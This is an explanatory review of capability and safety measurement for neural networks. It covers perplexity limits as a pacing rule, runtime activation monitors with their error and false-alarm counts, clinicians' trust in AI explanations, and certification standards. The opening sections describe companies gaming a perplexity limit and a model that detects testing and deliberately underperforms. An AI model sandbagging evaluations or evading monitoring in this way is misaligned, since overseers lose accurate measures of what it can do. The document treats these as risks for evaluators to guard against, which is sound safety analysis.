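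In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, models with the same perplexity still gained 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If that pattern held, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress (the 95% range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). But these models were developed without such a limit. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so progress could well be faster than this estimate.

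Manipulation is a greater danger with a limit than with an ordinary target. A company that wants low perplexity on unseen text has to build a model that predicts well, which is hard to fake. A company that has to stay above a minimum perplexity can easily make a good model look bad. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word with a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

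Auditors would notice that trick and could briefly retrain a suspect model to see what it can really do. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a company changing how it divides text into tokens or training its model to predict several tokens at once. They also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods under a limit, then use them all as soon as it was lifted. They still support a limit because they think slower progress is urgent, obvious manipulation would probably come to light, and the rules could improve over time.

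The two companies disagree less than they appear to, since Pachocki also wants other measurements and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. This seems right for a limit that companies have a strong reason to get around. But the additional measures are harder to define, and a model that can tell it is being tested might deliberately do badly on some.

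### Keeping a measure honest

The best-supported precaution is to have people who didn't build a defence try to break it, with full knowledge of how it works. Independent researchers repeatedly found serious weaknesses that the original developers had missed, even when the developers had looked for them.

It also helps to keep at least one measure out of training, as Hyatt and Lee proposed. They reported no experiment testing this, but later cases support the idea. Google could see that the decline in suspicious words was misleading because it also examined the solutions, and Meta learned from real users that its reward model's scores were misleading. For natural corruptions, this means holding back whole families of corruption, since Mintun and colleagues found that holding back different corruptions isn't enough if they look like the ones used in training.

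Quick robustness measures are still useful for early screening. *Auto-ART* reports that one such score, RDI, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack across ten networks, meaning they agreed on the order of about 91% of pairs of networks, and that screening with RDI was about 30 times faster. The tool's check for disrupted gradients detected 11 of 12 known cases. Ten networks is a small sample, and these results don't show that the agreement would hold if developers trained networks to get a good RDI. A team that uses such a score should therefore run the full attack on its final candidates, and compare the score with the attack again whenever it changes its training method.

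Fresh test data is a more expensive safeguard. Recht and colleagues' results suggest that a team that only compares finished networks may not need it often. A team that retrains on its own failures needs it much sooner, because each round makes the training data more like the test data. Someone should also check the disturbed images before they are added to the training or test set. If people can't recognise more than a quarter of the images behind the remaining "errors", as in the CIFAR-10 study, further training on those images is likely to teach the network the wrong thing.

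## Do the measures justify more trust in a network?

A questionnaire can measure how much people trust a network, but whether that trust is justified depends on how many wrong answers still get through, and how many right ones people reject, once a team adds a monitor or shows users an explanation. If a heatmap persuades doctors to accept every answer a network gives, their trust has risen, but they now repeat all of its mistakes. Useful evidence would make them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so the most informative studies report the two rates separately.

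### Monitors that compare activation patterns

A runtime monitor has to judge each answer without knowing the right one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, describe the method behind Ubotica's monitor:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again.
2. For each class, store the on-off pattern that every correctly classified image produces in a layer near the output.
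3. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons that are on in one and off in the other.
4. In operation, look for the new input's pattern in the set for the predicted class, and give a warning if it isn't there.

Suppose training images of cars produced only the pattern on-off-on in a three-neuron layer. A new image that the network labels "car" produces on-off-off, which differs in one neuron. The monitor gives a warning if the allowed distance is 0 but not if it is 1. Each increase in the allowed distance makes the monitor much more lenient, because in a layer of 40 neurons, 40 patterns differ from each stored pattern in one neuron and another 780 differ in two.

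The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which encodes them compactly as yes-or-no questions about the neurons. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor checks only the neurons with the most influence on the class.

The paper gives its results as percentages. For the standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, of which the network got 119 wrong, they correspond to these counts:

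| Allowed distance | Warnings | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | – | 1.19% |
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 1.01% |

At distance 0 the monitor catches 69% of the errors, but about eight in nine warnings are false alarms. At distance 2 nearly a third of the warnings are correct, but the monitor misses 84% of the errors. The better setting depends on what a warning triggers. Many false alarms are tolerable if a clerk only has to reread a digit, but not if a car brakes at each one. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest increasing the distance until a warning is likely to mean an error. That rule favours distance 2 here, but it doesn't account for missed errors.

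The trade-off was much better for stop signs, where the monitor covered 21 neurons. The percentages fit a set of 240 images, which would mean that false alarms fell from 71 to 5 between distance 0 and distance 3, while errors caught fell only from 8 to 6. This is encouraging, but it is based on only a few errors. The paper also doesn't compare the monitor with a simple check for low confidence, which ranked errors very well in Weiss and Tonella's study.

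The method does guarantee that any pattern that triggers a warning is outside the stored set. Its designers argue that this should make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. But the network's answer can still be right when the pattern is novel. The monitor may be more useful to developers than to users, because a rise in warnings during operation suggests that conditions have changed and the network needs new data.

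Later versions record more than whether a neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, points out that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the ranges have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, moving from the second range to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes one.

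### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often test monitors on how well they recognise inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that this is the wrong test, because a network can classify unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. In their example, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph and accepted every ordinary one would get a perfect score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But it would reject about four correct classifications for each error it caught, and it would miss every error on ordinary photographs.

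In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) judged monitors by errors instead. Their network detects the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. Another checks simple properties of the image, such as brightness. The third resembles the activation monitors above. It checks whether values near the network's output fall within ranges recorded for correct detections in training. The results below are for 2,212 simulated images, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

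| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, only slightly more than the 8.2% that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. The monitor of internal values was clearly the best of the three, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have, but about 18% of the answers it accepted were still wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many right answers for use in safety-critical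 systems.

The internal monitor also did badly under the strongest random noise, catching errors on only 4.7% of images when the network was wrong on 81.6%. A disturbance that corrupts the network's internal values can evidently corrupt the monitor's evidence too. The simple check of image properties rejected every image in that test and therefore caught every error.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) monitor learned features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They divide 512 features into "content", such as runway edges, and "style", such as haze or colour. A feature counts as content if it behaves the same way in images from four different sources. Their monitor uses 34 features, mostly content, to check whether the network has found enough of a runway to justify a prediction. Given one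 acceptable and one unacceptable input, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time. But they tested it on an artificial dataset, so its value in real landings is still unknown.

Monitors can also check whether a network's outputs make sense, without using its activations. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) follows objects over time and warns if, for example, a nearby pedestrian disappears from the network's output without leaving the area. It warned of over 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The approach depends on engineers thinking of the right rules, and the paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in them.

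### Highlighted images and doctors' decisions

Other measures are meant to help a person judge each answer. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), 30 optometrists each diagnosed ten retinal scans without AI help, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and coloured overlays marking the features behind it. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided.

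The optometrists were right in 81% of cases without AI, 75% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw the overlays. Yet they reported more trust in the AI when they saw the overlays.

Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, tested AI advice without explanations. Forty-five ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs, then graded them again at least a week later with a simulated AI that was wrong 30% of the time. The researchers had told them that the system could be highly accurate. Both studies separate right and wrong AI answers:

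| Readers | Help | Readers right when AI was right | Readers right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optometrists | Diagnosis | 94.8% | 27.8% |
| Optometrists | Diagnosis and overlays | 82.9% | 33.3% |
| Trainee ophthalmologists | Severity grade | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Expert ophthalmologists | Severity grade | 62.3% | 52.7% |

With the overlays, the optometrists scored 12 points lower when the AI was right and 6 points higher when it was wrong, though that gain could easily be chance. In one case the AI correctly called an eye normal, but the overlay marked a small area as a membrane, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane disorder. Only one disagreed with the AI on a matched scan without the overlay. The overlay accurately showed what the software had detected, but it drew attention to a detail that didn't matter.

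In the glaucoma results, trainees followed the AI more than experts did. The results don't clearly show that the AI's mistakes did harm, because the doctors as a group performed about as well when the AI was wrong as they had without it.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for explanations. Their network scores small patches of a retinal photograph separately and averages the scores, so the patches it highlights are the ones that determined its answer. On images where doctors had marked the signs of disease, 94% of the highlighted patches contained a marked sign, compared with 66% for a common type of heatmap computed after the fact from an ordinary network.

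Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the paper, looked for early diabetic eye disease. They were right 61% of the time when working alone, 76% when shown the network's answer and confidence, and 79% when also shown highlighted patches. The patches also cut the average decision time from about 15 seconds to 12. The network's answer improved the doctors' accuracy when the network was right, and the patches improved it further, but neither had a detectable effect when the network was wrong.

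This is much better than the result with overlays, but each condition had only 15 wrongly classified images, so the study could have missed moderate harm. The network was right on 75% of the images by design. A doctor who just copied it would have come close to the assisted scores, so much of the gain may have come from following the network rather than judging it well.

A larger study suggests that heatmaps add little to the network's grades. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade photographs from a set of 1,796. According to a summary by Ophthalmology 360, accuracy on moderate or worse disease was 79% without help, 88% with the network's grades and 89% with a heatmap as well. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* adds that assistance made the doctors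 less accurate on patients without the disease.

People can also trust a network too little. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, four doctors were right 44% of the time on average when working alone and 65% with an AI and its attention maps. The AI alone was right 84.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better to accept all its answers.

Surveys of trust can't settle whether the measures justify more trust in a network. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, but whether that was good depends on whether the answers clinicians trusted more were correct. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is more relevant because it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong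 ones. With explanations, clinicians' confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong, as it should with a good explanation, but the differences were too uncertain to rely on.

### Similar past cases

Ubotica planned to show doctors training images with similar activation patterns. The closest evidence is *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, in which nine readers raised their average accuracy from 62.2% to 84.9% when software showed them six similar images. But a majority vote of the six images' labels was right 89% of the time, so most readers would again have done better by copying the software. Two readers did beat the vote, which suggests that the images helped them reason.

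The average doesn't show what happened when most of the retrieved cases pointed to the wrong diagnosis, as they would have for many of the diseased eyes that Ubotica's network missed. *Mind the gap*, an article on image retrieval in radiology, adds that even a very similar case can mislead unless a biopsy or other reliable test has confirmed its diagnosis. A safer design might show the most similar cases from each plausible diagnosis, so the doctor has to compare them.

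### The missing link in a safety argument

Regulators and safety engineers can't inspect every answer a network gives, so they need an argument that failures will be rare enough. The diagram in *nn-dependability-kit* assigns each metric to a goal, but a metric is evidence only if the argument connects it to a claim about failures.

Suppose a team claims that its network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If the network detects all of about 3,000 test pedestrians, the team can be 95% confident in the claim, provided the tests are independent and representative of what the car will encounter. These conditions are hard to meet, but engineers can examine them.

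If the evidence is 90% neuron coverage, the argument also needs the premise that networks whose tests reach 90% coverage miss fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Nobody has established anything like this. A team could try by measuring coverage and later failure rates for many similar networks, then checking whether the relationship holds for new ones. It would also have to hold once teams started to aim for high coverage. The weak and inconsistent correlations in the replication studies make success unlikely.

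Other measures have a clearer role. Scenario coverage can show that the test pedestrians are not a fair sample, for instance because none appears at night. A runtime monitor can provide a failure rate directly, because the team can count the errors it misses. In the digit experiment, a monitor at distance 0 reduced the error rate among accepted answers from 1.19% to 0.40%. The 0.40% rate is usable evidence as long as operating conditions resemble the test.

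### Standards and guidance

Aviation has the most demanding target. Valentin and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for large passenger aircraft, which no team could demonstrate by testing alone. The existing software standard, DO-178C, also treats testing as only one part of verification. They report that guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, calls for monitoring a network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. Activation measurements could help certify a network by monitoring that internal representation, but they would have to check each prediction during flight, so a high neuron coverage score on a test set wouldn't satisfy the guidance.

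The University of York's AMLAS method guides developers through a safety case for a machine-learning component, from safety requirements to deployment. *Neural network verification for safety-critical applications*, by Grese and Pasareanu, is part of York's accompanying guidance on verification. It recommends formal proofs and doesn't mention neuron coverage. For example, if a network predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, a proof can show that no small change to a particular "fast" input will make it predict "slow". When a proof fails, the verification software produces a counterexample, which developers can use in retraining. Such proofs cover only the regions around chosen inputs, but they establish an exact property of the network's behaviour, which a coverage score doesn't.

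The ISO/IEC 24029 series also concerns robustness, and its second part deals with formal methods. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument. It is unclear whether an assessor would accept neuron coverage as part of that argument, but the team would still have to explain what the coverage figure implies about failures.

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* describes coverage measures as likely candidates for use in certification because they resemble established measures for ordinary software. But it says that it isn't well understood which coverage criterion, if any, shows that a network has been tested enough. Given that uncertainty, similarity to established measures seems a poor reason to use coverage to certify a network.

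### What engineers at Axis could use

Song and colleagues kept five studies in their review at Axis Communications, including the 2018 paper on dependability metrics. They had first excluded the paper because it was about measuring networks for cars, then readmitted it for its treatment of completeness in training data. They liked the idea but thought it needed further investigation before Axis could apply it to counting people.

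Another team at the company tried using surprise, the distance-based comparison with training activations, to decide which data to collect next. After comparing it with several alternatives, the team chose a method for finding mislabelled examples instead, partly because calculating surprise didn't scale. Axis works with between 100,000 and 10 million images, typically in full high definition, while much of the research uses far smaller collections of images 32 pixels wide.

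The counting team's main measure was a score that combined missed people with false counts, calculated separately for each scene. The team ran these tests every night and every week. Rare failures mattered little to the team, because missing one person in an unusual hat hardly changes an hourly total. They matter much more for the company's security products, which must detect rare events such as an intruder crawling under the camera. A search for unusual activations would have to prove useful for those products, by finding intruders that the ordinary tests miss.
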